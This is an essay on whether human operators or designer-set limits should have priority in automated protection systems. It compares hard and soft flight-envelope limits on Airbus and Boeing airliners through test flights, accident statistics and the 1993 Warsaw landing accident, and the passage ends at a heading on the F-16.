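# Operator judgement against designer-set safety limits: who should have priority in automated protection systems

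## What the conflict is and the terms needed to discuss it

An automated protection system monitors a machine and intervenes when its state nears a limit that the designers set in advance. Airliners, hospital infusion pumps, railways and some cars have such systems. Operators seldom notice them because ordinary work stays far within the limits. Occasionally, though, an operator demands something beyond a limit. Someone has to decide, before the machine goes into service, whether it will then follow the operator's command or enforce the limit.

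Suppose an airliner is descending towards a hillside and the terrain warning sounds. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, where computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, the manufacturer's procedure is to pull the stick fully back and apply full thrust. According to Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, the speed brakes then retract if they were out, the nose comes up, and the computers hold the aircraft at its limit for either angle of attack or load factor. The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air; above a critical value the wing stalls and loses lift. The *load factor* is lift divided by weight, stated in g, and measures how hard a manoeuvre loads the structure. These limits stop the pilot from using everything the aircraft could aerodynamically deliver,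 and Rogers worries that the difference might have been enough to clear the hill.

His committee flew simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330 and in a Boeing 777, whose limits a pilot can override, and found no distinct advantage for the Boeing arrangement. The evaluators still preferred it because a situation might arise that the designers had not foreseen. The dispute is therefore partly about measured performance and partly about whom to trust in situations nobody has tested.

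### The parties, and when each of them judges

The *operator* is the person controlling the machine at the time, such as a pilot, reactor operator, prescriber or driver. The *designer* is anyone who set or approved the limit before the machine went into use, not only the manufacturer's engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, writes extra requirements for design features that its ordinary rules do not cover. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 specify how much load factor the limiter must leave available to the pilot, so the regulator helped set the limit. Hospital staff may also be designers, since the glossary in *Get smart, Canada* (Sproul and Newman, 2023) describes the dose limits in infusion pumps as set by the facility itself.

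A *protective limit* is a boundary set at design time beyond which the protection system warns, resists, blocks or acts. Some restrictions on operators serve other purposes. Rogers mentions an airline that capped the engines of its Airbus A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although they were certified for 23,500. He gives lower fuel burn and longer engine life as the reasons for such caps. Such a cap may matter a great deal in an emergency, but it is not based on a judgement about what is safe, so a defence of safety limits does not apply to it.

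The *protection system* is the equipment that senses the machine's state and applies the designer's limit. It is a party to the conflict only in a limited sense, because it does not judge what the limit should be. The conflict is between two human judgements, the designer's and the operator's, which can be made years apart. Airbus applied to the FAA for certification of the A380 in August 1998, and the special conditions took effect in March 2006. A pilot who pulls against the A380's load-factor limit today is opposing a decision from that period.

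The designer had time, test flights and the accident record, but could judge only a class of situations. The operator has perhaps a few seconds to judge the particular situation they are in. The designer's judgement has to hold for every situation in the class, including those nobody has yet met. Rogers gives an example from the Airbus A300, in which a monitor triggered a reset and self-test whenever the roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second. The designers had assumed that no A300 would ever roll that fast, in normal or emergency flight. When one did during an upset, the crew temporarily lost all their cockpit displays.

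### Hard limits, soft limits and the errors each permits

A *hard limit* is one the operator cannot exceed while the protection system is working in its normal mode. The A380, for example, will not exceed its load-factor limit however hard the pilot pulls. A *soft limit* resists or warns but gives way if the operator persists, as when an infusion pump flags a high dose but delivers it once the nurse confirms the entry. An *override* is an operator's action that sets a protective limit aside. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes one on the Canadair regional jet, where a toggle switch beside the captain's knee disconnects the stick pusher, a device that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall. Operators can override many soft limits without a switch, by pulling harder or pressing a button a second time.

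The words "in its normal mode" matter because, according to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), the protections on its aircraft remain available after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. With infusion pumps, Sproul and Newman's glossary says that nobody can override a hard limit. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* adds that a clinician who meets one must either reprogram the infusion or stop using the dose-checking software. If the clinician stops using the software, the limit no longer applies to that infusion. *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its drug library made up about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations.

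A limit can fail in two opposite ways, one of which is a *wrong block*, where it stops a demand that would have been the better action. Rogers describes an Airbus A320 that hydroplaned after landing on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's logic withheld reverse thrust until it sensed weight on both main wheels. That took too long, and the aircraft could not stop on the remaining runway.

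In a *wrong crossing*, the operator gets past a limit that should have held. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) models a car whose steering wheel stiffens when a lane change looks dangerous. A driver who turns it harder and moves into the path of a faster car has made a wrong crossing.

Both terms depend on what would have happened otherwise, which the event alone may not reveal. Code7700's *alpha protection*, a page on a website for pilots, discusses a landing in a fly-by-wire Gulfstream. The pilot made a series of large, rapid pitch inputs close to the ground and then held the stick fully back through touchdown, while the angle-of-attack limiter withheld some of the nose-up control. The pitch inputs had made the limiter engage earlier, and the pilot had also violated flight-manual procedures. However poor the flying in the seconds before,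 whether this was a wrong block depends on whether more nose-up control at that moment would have softened the landing or stalled the wing.

### Slips, malfunctions and sabotage

Much of what protection systems stop involves no disagreement between operator and designer. In a *slip*, the operator makes a demand without intending it. *TJC offers tips to boost smart infusion pump safety* gives the standard example, in which a clinician accidentally enters an amount outside the limits and the pump will not run the infusion as entered. A clinician shown the number would immediately agree with the designer that it was wrong.

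A slip and a considered demand can reach the machine as the same keystrokes or the same movement of a stick. The FAA's text for the A380 says that load-factor limiting stops the pilot "inadvertently or intentionally" exceeding the limit, and the US Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* for a business jet, the Dassault Falcon 6X, repeat the phrase. A hard limit installed to stop slips therefore also blocks deliberate demands, whether or not anyone has argued that it should. A soft limit partly separates the two, because a person who slipped will usually withdraw the demand on seeing the warning, but this fails when people confirm warnings out of habit.

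A driver who pulls out without having seen a faster car has made a mistaken judgement rather than a slip, because the driver meant to change lanes but was wrong about the road. A conflict of judgement requires only that the operator wants an action that the limit forbids, even if the operator or the designer is badly informed. Mistaken judgements like the driver's therefore fall within the subject, and they make up a good part of the argument for hard limits.

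A *malfunction* is an equipment failure. Citing a conversation with Boeing's director of flight test, Rogers reports cases in which lightning welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes, the small sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. The flight computer received false data and the crew received false stall warnings. In such cases the designer's limit may be right, but the system is applying it to a state the aircraft is not in. Other failures do not involve a limit. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* lists pumps that lose power, have a broken component or stop because the patient has moved and kinked the tubing.

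Writers on this subject often treat malfunctions and wrong blocks as the same thing, as Rogers does with Warsaw. After that accident he recommended an override for a "malfunctioning" ground-sensing system, yet by his own account the logic did what its designers had specified, in a case they had not envisioned. Welded vanes are a reason to let the crew disconnect failed equipment, but an argument for letting the crew exceed a limit that working equipment is applying to correct data needs cases like Warsaw. The two can look the same to the pilot, though, and one switch may serve for both.

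Sabotage falls outside the subject for another reason. A person who intends harm is not trying to choose the safest course, so there is no disagreement about safety to resolve. Protective limits also may not stop such a person. A load-factor limit, for example, restricts how sharply an aircraft can manoeuvre but does not prevent a gentle descent into the ground.

### Acting for the operator and preventing the operator

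Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two cases in which a computer might intervene. In case alpha, the operator has not done something the situation requires. For example, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does not respond. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. In case beta, the operator is doing something that does not fit the situation, such as starting a lane change with a faster car coming up behind. The computer can then warn the driver, stiffen the wheel, or temporarily ignore the steering input.

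The A380 has both kinds of function in one part of its flight controls. When the angle of attack reaches a set high value, a function called alpha-floor increases thrust without waiting for the crew. A separate function caps the angle of attack even when the pilot is commanding a higher one, and the crew cannot override it.

The subject here is case beta, in which the operator wants to do something the limit forbids. In case alpha, the operator has usually demanded nothing that conflicts with the limit, and the main questions are whether the computer has read the situation correctly and how much harm a false alarm would do. Operators seem to react differently to the two cases. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic action in case alpha but did not fully accept a hard block in case beta, even though the block prevented accidents better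 than a warning did. The experimenters assumed a computer that never misread the traffic or the driver, so false blocks in the simulator cannot explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they failed to do but resist one that blocks what they want to do.

One case can turn into the other. Rogers discusses a proposal to make the aircraft that became the A380 climb automatically after a terrain warning. This begins as case alpha, but it becomes case beta if the warning is false and the pilot tries to stop the climb. Rogers' main objection was that the pilot could not override the system at that point.

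### The same question in other industries, and two simple answers

*Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the safety podcast DisasterCast, calls this the "Question of Final Authority" and describes it in fields well beyond aviation. With a smart infusion pump, the question is whether a doctor may exceed the dose limit. Railways have interlockings, which keep signals and points from being set for conflicting movements, and must decide whether staff may override one to move a train out of danger. Some military engines have a "battle short", which lets them run past their thermal limits in combat or an emergency. In road transport, the question is whether equipment should enforce the speed limit or leave the driver in control. The stakes and the time available differ a good deal between these machines, which is a reason to doubt that one answer will fit them all.

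Two simple rules could settle a conflict between an operator's demand and a limit. Under the *operator-first rule*, the machine carries out the demand, and under the *designer-first rule*, the limit holds. A soft limit applies the operator-first rule with a warning or some resistance added, while a hard limit applies the designer-first rule. The operator-first rule prevents wrong blocks, but every wrong crossing that an operator attempts will succeed. The designer-first rule prevents wrong crossings for as long as the system works, but it leaves every wrong block in place.

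Both rules have defenders in aviation. Rogers' committee held that the pilot in command arbitrates any conflict, because only that person can make decisions on the scene and in real time. John Lauber, then head of Airbus' safety office in Washington, defended hard limits, telling Evans that their purpose was to keep aircraft out of situations in which a pilot would need to exceed them. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350-900 accept one such limit, stating that the agency had no regulatory or safety reason to inhibit load-factor limiting. Yet neither man held his rule absolutely. Rogers' committee accepted that pilot authority does not necessarily include using the controls in a way that endangers the structure, though later in its report it asked that pilots have the choice between hitting the ground and overstressing the aircraft. When Evans suggested that there might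 be circumstances the designers had not foreseen, Lauber conceded that there probably were some.

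## Hard and soft limits compared in two airliners

The Airbus A330 and the Boeing 777 allow a fairly close comparison of hard and soft limits. Both are twin-engined wide-body airliners with fly-by-wire controls, but they respond differently when the pilot tries to exceed a limit. Rogers' committee flew the two aircraft through the same kind of emergency manoeuvre, and Airbus publishes accident rates for the generation of aircraft that includes both. Neither the tests nor the rates establish which design is safer.

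### A full pull in the A330

Suppose a pilot pulls the A330's sidestick fully back. In a conventional aircraft that would set a position of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. In the A330 it sets a target for how the aircraft should respond. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center and the FAA, describe the quantity Airbus uses for the target, which engineers call C* ("C-star"). In its original form it is

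C* = Δn + (V₀/g) · q

where Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the rate at which the nose is rising, g is the acceleration due to gravity and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. With those values, a nose rising at 3 degrees per second counts for about as much as an extra 0.66 g. Airbus varies the weight given to q with airspeed, so its version is not exactly this one. The computers compare the target with what the sensors measure, keep adding up the difference, and move the elevator until the difference disappears.

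The limits restrict the targets a pilot can set. Rogers gives the A330's 1999 values. In the *clean* configuration, with flaps and slats retracted, the load factor could range from -1 g to +2.5 g. With flaps extended, the range was 0 g to 2.0 g. The nose could rise to 30 degrees above the horizon or drop to 15 degrees below it, and the bank angle was limited to 67 degrees. If the pilot held the stick fully forward, the speed settled 16 knots above the normal maximum.

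Near the stall, the computers stop using C*, and the stick position corresponds directly to an angle of attack. A centred stick commands the angle at which the protection switched on. A fully pulled stick commands the largest angle the system allows, which Niedermeier and Lambregts say is generally below the one that gives maximum lift. No stick position corresponds to a larger angle, so the pilot cannot command one.

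Airspeed determines which limit an aircraft reaches first when the pilot pulls the controls fully back. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of speed, so the maximum load factor a wing can produce is (V/Vₛ)², where V is the airspeed and Vₛ is the stalling speed in level flight. Setting this equal to 2.5 gives V ≈ 1.6 Vₛ. Below that speed, the wing would stall before it reached 2.5 g, so only the angle-of-attack limit matters. Above it, the wing could generate more load than the structure is designed to carry in service, so the load-factor limit applies.

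Niedermeier and Lambregts give a reason for these limits besides the unreliability of pilots. A conventional aircraft that slows below its trimmed speed tends to drop its nose and speed up again, so a pilot who wants to stay slow has to keep pulling back. Certification rules require this behaviour. An aircraft controlled through C* lacks it, because the computers hold the flight path even as the speed changes. If the thrust is too low and the stick is centred, the aircraft gets slower and the pilot feels nothing in the stick. Airbus therefore needed hard limits at the edges of the speed range to make up for the natural warning its control method had removed, and so reach a level of safety equivalent to the rule.

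Later documents support most of what Rogers wrote. Airbus listed the same families of protection in 2023. The four load-factor values also appear in *Normal Load Factor limiting System* (2010), a certification paper in which EASA, the European regulator, set conditions for the newer A350. EASA set the values as minimums, so the limiter must leave the pilot at least 2.5 g clean and 2.0 g with flaps. EASA notes that it had proposed similar conditions for the A330. If those conditions used the same values, Airbus gave the A330's pilots the smallest range of load factor that the regulator would accept.

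Rogers' remaining claim was that the pilot had "no approved or readily discernable method" of overriding the protections. This claim needs a qualification about what happens when the sensors fail.

### How the 777 resists and then complies

The 777's computers also work from C*, but Boeing added a term for speed. The pilot sets a reference speed with switches on the control wheel. If the aircraft flies slower than the reference, the computers lower the nose unless the pilot keeps pulling the column. Boeing kept the natural warning that Airbus had lost and built its stall protection on it.

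As the aircraft slows towards the stall, the protection works in stages. The computers do not accept a reference speed below a set minimum, so below that speed the pilot must pull steadily on the column and cannot trim the force away. Closer to the stall, the force needed to pull the column further back rises more steeply. The system that automatically adjusts the tailplane to relieve the pilot's effort stops working in the nose-up direction, and a stick shaker vibrates the column. If the pilot keeps pulling despite all this, the aircraft follows the command and stalls.

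Overspeed protection works the same way with the forces reversed, so the pilot has to push harder and harder to exceed the maximum speed. For bank angle, the control wheel turns against the pilot. The 777's protection is weakest for load factor. Rogers reports that, apart from the increasing pull force, the pilot has no sign that the aircraft has reached its 2.5 g design limit, although under some loadings the wing can produce more than 4 g. Airliners usually have no instrument showing g. A soft limit is supposed to make the operator aware of crossing it, but a 777 pilot could cross this one without knowing.

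The pilot can also shut off the primary flight computers with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. The column then commands the control surfaces directly. Because a strong enough pull already overrides the ordinary limits, the switch is mainly useful for shutting off malfunctioning computers.

Boeing's choice may owe as much to hardware as to any view about pilots. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan suggesting that rising force works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance, such as a sidestick. He concluded that Airbus may have had no choice but to use hard limits. This evidence is second-hand, and the research may not have covered every way of building a sidestick. Still, the two manufacturers' limits are not clear evidence of what each thought about authority.

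Niedermeier and Lambregts, writing more than a decade after Rogers, describe the same scheme of rising forces on the 777 and list a direct mode among its backups. They add that Boeing kept the design concept for its next fly-by-wire airliner, the 787. Their paper is more than ten years old, so the confirmation for the 777 is less recent than that for the Airbus.

### When the A330's limits disappear or act on false data

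The description of the A330 so far applies to its normal mode, which Airbus calls *normal law*. The aircraft also has two lower modes, *alternate law*, in which some or all protections are lost, and *direct law*, in which the stick moves the elevator directly instead of setting a target. Airbus attributes the loss of protections only to multiple failures, but *Flight Control Laws*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, says that failures of certain systems can also lead to alternate law.

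Flight computers give up protections when sensors fail because the protections depend on measurements. A computer without reliable airspeed or angle of attack cannot determine where the limit lies, and enforcing it anyway could be worse than not enforcing it. But the crew then loses the protection while already dealing with a failure. In 2009 ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls went into a form of alternate law with no angle-of-attack protection. The co-pilot held the nose up for long periods, the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea. The hard limit had become a soft one, weaker than the 777's because an Airbus sidestick does not get heavier near the stall.

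The system can also stay in normal law and still fail to protect the aircraft. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe an Airbus A320, an aircraft with the same type of protection, that crashed near Perpignan in 2008. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen in position. The computers compared the three readings and rejected the one that differed, which was the only correct one. The pilots then slowed down to check that the angle-of-attack protection worked. It did not engage, and the aircraft stalled. By then the automatic trim had moved the tailplane to its full nose-up setting, and the nose rose from 8 to 58 degrees even with the stick held fully forward for 25 seconds.

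False readings can do the reverse and trigger the protection when nothing is wrong. EASA's *Angle Of Attack Probe Conic Plates* (2013) describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack probes became blocked during a climb. A similar event on an A321, with two blocked probes, led to EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2014), which covered the A330 because it has the same systems. According to the directive, a blocked probe keeps reporting the same angle of attack, while the angle at which the protection engages falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to that of sound) rises. When the threshold falls to the frozen reading during a climb, the computers respond as if the aircraft were about to stall and order the nose down. If the aircraft speeds up as a result, the threshold falls further and the order continues. EASA says that in the worst case the pilot cannot stop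 it even with the stick fully back.

EASA required airlines to add an emergency procedure to the flight manual before the next flight. The first step is to leave one of the three air data units on and turn off the other two, according to AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), a trade newspaper report. With only one unit on, the computers have nothing to compare its readings with, so the aircraft leaves normal law and the pilot regains full control of the elevator. The US regulator, the FAA, adopted the same requirement in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015).

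The A330 has had an approved way to remove its angle-of-attack protection since at least 2014, which Rogers could not have known in 1999. It is a weak override, though, because the crew must first work out that the protection is acting on bad data, then find two switches that do not move the elevator and are not labelled as controlling the protection, while the nose is going down. According to AIN, false stall warnings may continue afterwards. The procedure is also meant for a malfunction, and gives no permission to a pilot whose sensors are working and who judges that clearing a hill requires exceeding the limit. EASA called the directive an interim action, so today's manuals may contain a different procedure.

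A 777 pilot who received the same false reading would presumably feel the column get heavier and shake, and could override it by pulling harder. This is an advantage of soft limits, but it applies only to faults in the protections. In 2005 a 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched up to nearly 20 degrees because a software error had let a previously failed accelerometer back into the control calculations. The aircraft's limits did not cause this. Any aircraft that computes control movements from sensor data can make an unwanted movement when the data are wrong, whether its limits are hard or soft.

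### The terrain-escape flights of 1999

Besides comparing the two aircraft, Rogers' committee wanted to test how pilots should pull up after a terrain warning. The industry's standard advice was to raise the nose at 3 degrees per second, a gentle rate meant to keep pilots from stalling or overstressing conventional aircraft. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back instead. No US airline flying Airbus aircraft followed that advice, because none thought it prudent.

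After practising in the manufacturers' engineering simulators, the pilots flew a 777-300 from Seattle and an A330-200 from Toulouse. They simulated terrain escapes at a safe height by descending at 1,500 feet per minute and pulling up at a chosen altitude. They did this at approach speed with landing flaps and wheels down, and again at a faster speed with flaps and wheels up. Four evaluation pilots took part in the 777 flight and three in the A330 flight, but Rogers is listed on the test cards as the pilot for the terrain manoeuvres on both aircraft. None of the pilots held a licence rating for either type. Those on the A330 flight were all rated on the A320, which has very similar controls, so they may have found the A330 easier to fly than the 777.

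The cards list ten terrain runs on the A330 and seven on the 777. Rogers published measurements from four on each aircraft:

| Aircraft and configuration | Pull | Nose-up rate (deg/s) | Load factor (g) | Time below starting height (s) | Height lost (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, about 145 knots | Gentle | 3.2 | 1.38 | 7.8 | 75 or 82 |
| A330, landing flaps, about 145 knots | Full back stick | 6.0 | 1.44 | 5.3 | 35 or 52 |
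| A330, clean, 250 knots | Gentle | 3.2 | 1.76 | 5.7 | 68 |
| A330, clean, 250 knots | Full back stick | 5.5 | 1.83 | 3.4 | 40 |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | Moderate | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 50 |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | Rapid | 7.6 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 67 |
| 777, clean, 300 knots | Moderate | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 80 |
| 777, clean, 300 knots | Rapid | 6.0 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 60 |

Two rows have two values because Rogers' report gives inconsistent figures. In its text and graph, the A330 with landing flaps lost 75 feet in the gentle pull and 35 feet with full back stick, but its results table gives 82 and 52 feet. Full back stick lost less height in both sets of figures. The comparison with the 777 depends on which set is right. The 777's best result with landing flaps was a loss of 50 feet, so the A330 lost 15 feet less if the text is right and 2 feet more if the table is right.

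The study's most secure finding is that pulling as hard as possible on the A330 lost less height than flying it gently, in both configurations. When the gently flown aircraft had climbed back to its starting height, the other was 115 feet above that height with landing flaps and 172 feet above it clean. This took no special skill, since pilots only had to hold the stick against its stop. The hard limit made this crude action close to the best one, but airlines had been giving up that benefit by telling pilots to fly the Airbus like an older aircraft. United Airlines changed its procedure as a result of the finding.

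An aggressive pull helped less consistently in the 777. With the flaps and landing gear up, the rapid pull reduced the height lost by 20 feet. With landing flaps it increased the loss by 17 feet, although the simulator had predicted an improvement. In that run the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees, far enough to set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing at 105 knots with its engines at full thrust, because the steep climb had used up its speed. The soft limit had let the pilot go past the warning to get the most out of the aircraft, which left it unable to climb any further. However, the aircraft spent about a second less below its starting height than in the moderate pull, which might have mattered if there had been a low ridge ahead.

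The committee's finding of no distinct advantage for either aircraft applied only to what it called *open-loop* performance, in which the pilot makes a set input and lets the aircraft respond. In *closed-loop* flying, where the pilot keeps correcting towards a target, pilots got more consistent results in the A330 and reached the target sooner.

### Why the flights do not settle the question

The two aircraft flew under different conditions. The A330 weighed 402,600 pounds, slightly over its maximum landing weight, and the 777 weighed 501,000 pounds, about 4% under its maximum. The A330 began its clean runs at 250 knots and the 777 at 300. At the higher speed, a wing at the same angle of attack produces 44% more lift, so the 777 may have reached 2.25 g, compared with the A330's 1.83 g, because of its speed rather than the difference in limits. The gentle pulls also differed, because neither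 cockpit displayed how fast the nose was rising and the pilots had to judge it by feel.

Each row of the table is also a single run. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute drops 25 feet per second, so a pilot who starts to pull up one second late loses about 25 feet more. Most of the differences between the two aircraft are smaller than that. The committee would have needed many runs with several pilots to separate the effect of the design from that of the pilot's timing, but flight time was very limited.

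A more basic problem is that the load factors in the table never reach 2.5 g. In the A330 with landing flaps, full back stick gave 1.44 g, well short of the 2.0 g limit for that configuration. The hardest pull in the 777 gave 2.25 g. The flights therefore never reached the load factors that a 777 pilot can command and an A330 pilot cannot. The committee could hardly have tested them, since it had to avoid damaging the aircraft, and concerns about structural safety led to last-minute changes in the programme. For recovery from a high-speed dive, where more than 2.5 g could matter, Rogers relied on a simulator run of the Boeing 727, an older type with conventional controls.

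The angle-of-attack and pitch limits were better tested, because the pilot was demanding everything the system would give. Full back stick took the A330 to 26 degrees nose-up with landing flaps and 31 degrees clean, roughly its pitch limit. With landing flaps, the aircraft also came close enough to the stall to trigger the automatic increase in thrust. The results were good, which is evidence that these limits hinder an ordinary terrain escape very little.

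But every run was an ordinary terrain escape, flown in a working aircraft from a steady, wings-level descent. Designers had anticipated this case, and both manufacturers had written procedures for it. The flights therefore could not test the committee's reason for preferring soft limits. The committee's pilots fairly called that preference subjective, since the one measured difference in handling had favoured the A330.

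### What the accident rates compare

Millions of airline flights might reveal a difference between the designs that a handful of flights cannot. In 2023 Airbus stated that loss-of-control accidents were 89% lower for the latest generations of aircraft with flight envelope protection, its name for the limits described here. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), Airbus' newest edition of the underlying figures, reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in its fourth generation of jets than in its third, and that the rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroy the aircraft is 89% lower.

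These comparisons are between generations of aircraft. The third generation consists of aircraft from 1980 onwards with electronic displays but mostly conventional controls, such as the Boeing 757 and 767 and the later 737s. The fourth consists of fly-by-wire aircraft, including the A330, which has Airbus' hard limits, and the 777 and 787, which have Boeing's soft ones. It also includes Embraer's E-Jets, whose fly-by-wire system Niedermeier and Lambregts class as simple, with little or no artificial stability. Airbus' 91% figure cannot show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because the fourth generation includes both.

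The 91% figure might still show that limits of some kind are better than none. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count that supports this. It found 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths, and none involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. The accidents near Perpignan and over the Atlantic came shortly after that count, and in both the protection was not working. But new aircraft differ from old ones in more than their flight controls, and Airbus attributes a notable part of the long-term improvement to regulation, safety culture and training. The 91% figure also averages over 1958 to 2025, so it includes several years of third-generation flying in the 1980s before the first fourth-generation aircraft entered service.

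Comparing only the last ten years removes that last difficulty. Over that decade, third-generation aircraft had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and fourth-generation aircraft had none. Since fourth-generation aircraft with hard limits and those with soft limits both had no such accidents, the figures don't show which kind of limit is safer. The same is true of collisions with terrain, the danger that Rogers' committee had simulated, because no fourth-generation aircraft of any make had a fatal one in the decade.

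The absence of fatal loss-of-control accidents is stronger evidence for Airbus than for Boeing because Airbus aircraft make far more flights. They made 79% of the fourth generation's 21 million flights in 2025, which leaves about 4.4 million for all other makes. If those other aircraft had been only as safe as the third generation, with 0.06 accidents per million flights, and traffic had matched 2025's in every year, they would have had about 2.6 fatal loss-of-control accidents in ten years. The chance of having none would have been about 7%. The 777 and 787 made only some of those flights, so their chance of having none through luck alone is higher. The same calculation gives about ten expected accidents for the Airbus fleet, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its record. The record is therefore good evidence that modern Airbus aircraft lose control less often than the older generation,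 but much weaker evidence for or against Boeing's soft limits.

The definitions also exclude some of the accidents most relevant to this dispute. Airbus counts an accident as loss of control only if a system failure was not its main cause, so an accident caused mainly by a protection acting on false data would go into a different category. The statistics also exclude test and acceptance flights. They therefore omit the A320 that stalled near Perpignan during an acceptance flight at the end of a lease, when the crew was relying on the hard limit.

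## The argument for giving the operator priority

The test flights of 1999 gave Rogers' committee no measured reason to prefer soft limits, and accident rates have not supplied one since. The case for letting operators exceed limits therefore rests mostly on argument. Its premises are scattered through Rogers' paper and the law and books he cites. Put in order, they are:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet.
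2. The operator can see the situation the machine is in now.
3. A hard limit therefore replaces some operator errors with designer errors, and nobody can correct a designer error while it is happening.
4. Whoever answers for the outcome must have the means to affect it.

The conclusion is that the operator-first rule applies to every protective limit. Premises 1 to 3 make an argument about safety. Premise 4 is about responsibility, and someone could accept it while rejecting the other three.

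Rogers states the safety argument too strongly when he writes that denying pilots an override supposes that the designer has evaluated every possible contingency. A designer may know that a hard limit will sometimes be wrong and still choose it, expecting that operators would more often be wrong to override a soft one. Premises 1 to 3 show only that hard limits will sometimes do harm, not that they do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on what happens in actual emergencies, and Rogers cites three that are worth examining in detail.

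### Warsaw, 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904 reached Warsaw as a cold front was crossing the airport. Earlier arrivals had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, so the crew flew faster than usual, as their airline's manual allowed. The tower reported a wind that amounted to a slight headwind, but at touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft came in about 29 knots above the 130 knots recommended for its weight. The pilot was banking slightly to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

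Until then the crew had almost no means of stopping the aircraft. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift, would deploy only with a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing gear or with wheels on both sides turning at the equivalent of 72 knots. The thrust reversers required that same load. The wheel brakes could not work until the wheels spun up, which happened slowly on the flooded runway. The crew had set the reverser levers to full about five seconds before the logic released the reversers, and the Main Commission found that a crew cannot override this lock-out even in an emergency. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died.

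An override would probably have helped if the crew had used it at once. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated where the aircraft would have stopped if braking had begun as soon as the right main wheels and the nosewheel were down. He was an engineer with past connections to Airbus, though he worked independently of the company. His answer, with everything else unchanged, was 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. (His discussion quotes 2,510 metres, but that figure also assumes that the tyres had gripped the runway instead of riding on the water.)

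The crew could have lost little more than a second and still stopped on the runway, since the recorded speeds imply that each second of delay after the nosewheel touched would have added roughly 50 metres. They moved the reverser levers to full about one second after the nosewheel touched. An override built into the lever, which took effect immediately on a harder pull whatever the sensors showed, might just have kept them on the runway. A separate switch would probably have been too late to do so, because they would have reached for it only after realising that nothing was happening. If they had used it within about three seconds, the aircraft would still have stopped at about the embankment, instead of hitting it at nearly 60 knots. Leyman had to guess some of his inputs, so none of these figures is accurate to within 50 metres.

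Airliners have had overrides of this kind. Rogers notes that on older airliners, pilots could raise the speed brakes by hand and override the lock on reverse thrust when the landing-gear switch failed to sense the ground. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, the manufacturer at first restricted reverse thrust at low speed, partly to spare the engines. At the suggestion of the pilots' union, it later let pilots pull the lever past a stop to get full reverse thrust in an emergency.

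Warsaw supports premise 1 only in a weaker form, because the designers had not foreseen this landing but could have. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus' manual let crews add 15 knots for wind shear, and Lufthansa's let them add 20. Lufthansa's limit left a margin of 3 knots for gusts in the weather that called for the extra speed. Anyone who had compared the manuals with the braking logic could have found the problem.

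The Main Commission had asked Airbus to study an emergency override. According to Rogers, Airbus instead corrected the designer's error by changing the logic so that the speed brakes rise slightly when one wheel senses weight, which presses the aircraft onto the runway. This came too late for the people on board, and premise 3 is right that nobody could correct the error during those nine seconds. But a correction by the designer protects every later flight, whereas a pilot who overrides a bad limit corrects it only for that flight.

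As for premise 2, the crew had a poor picture of their situation even though they were on the spot. Their instruments showed the tailwind, and they talked about the wind changing but didn't act on it. After the right wheels touched lightly, they believed that both main gears were down. They were wrong, although they correctly judged that they needed to stop. The lock-out exists to catch this sort of mistake, where a pilot believes the aircraft is on the ground when it is only partly there.

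The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and found that abandoning the landing was justified and still feasible. It added that the aircraft's design and the manual's limited guidance on landing distances had affected the crew's actions. The override would thus have been a remedy for an emergency that the crew had largely caused, but it would still have been worth having because the passengers had no say in the approach speed.

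### The deep stall of the F-16

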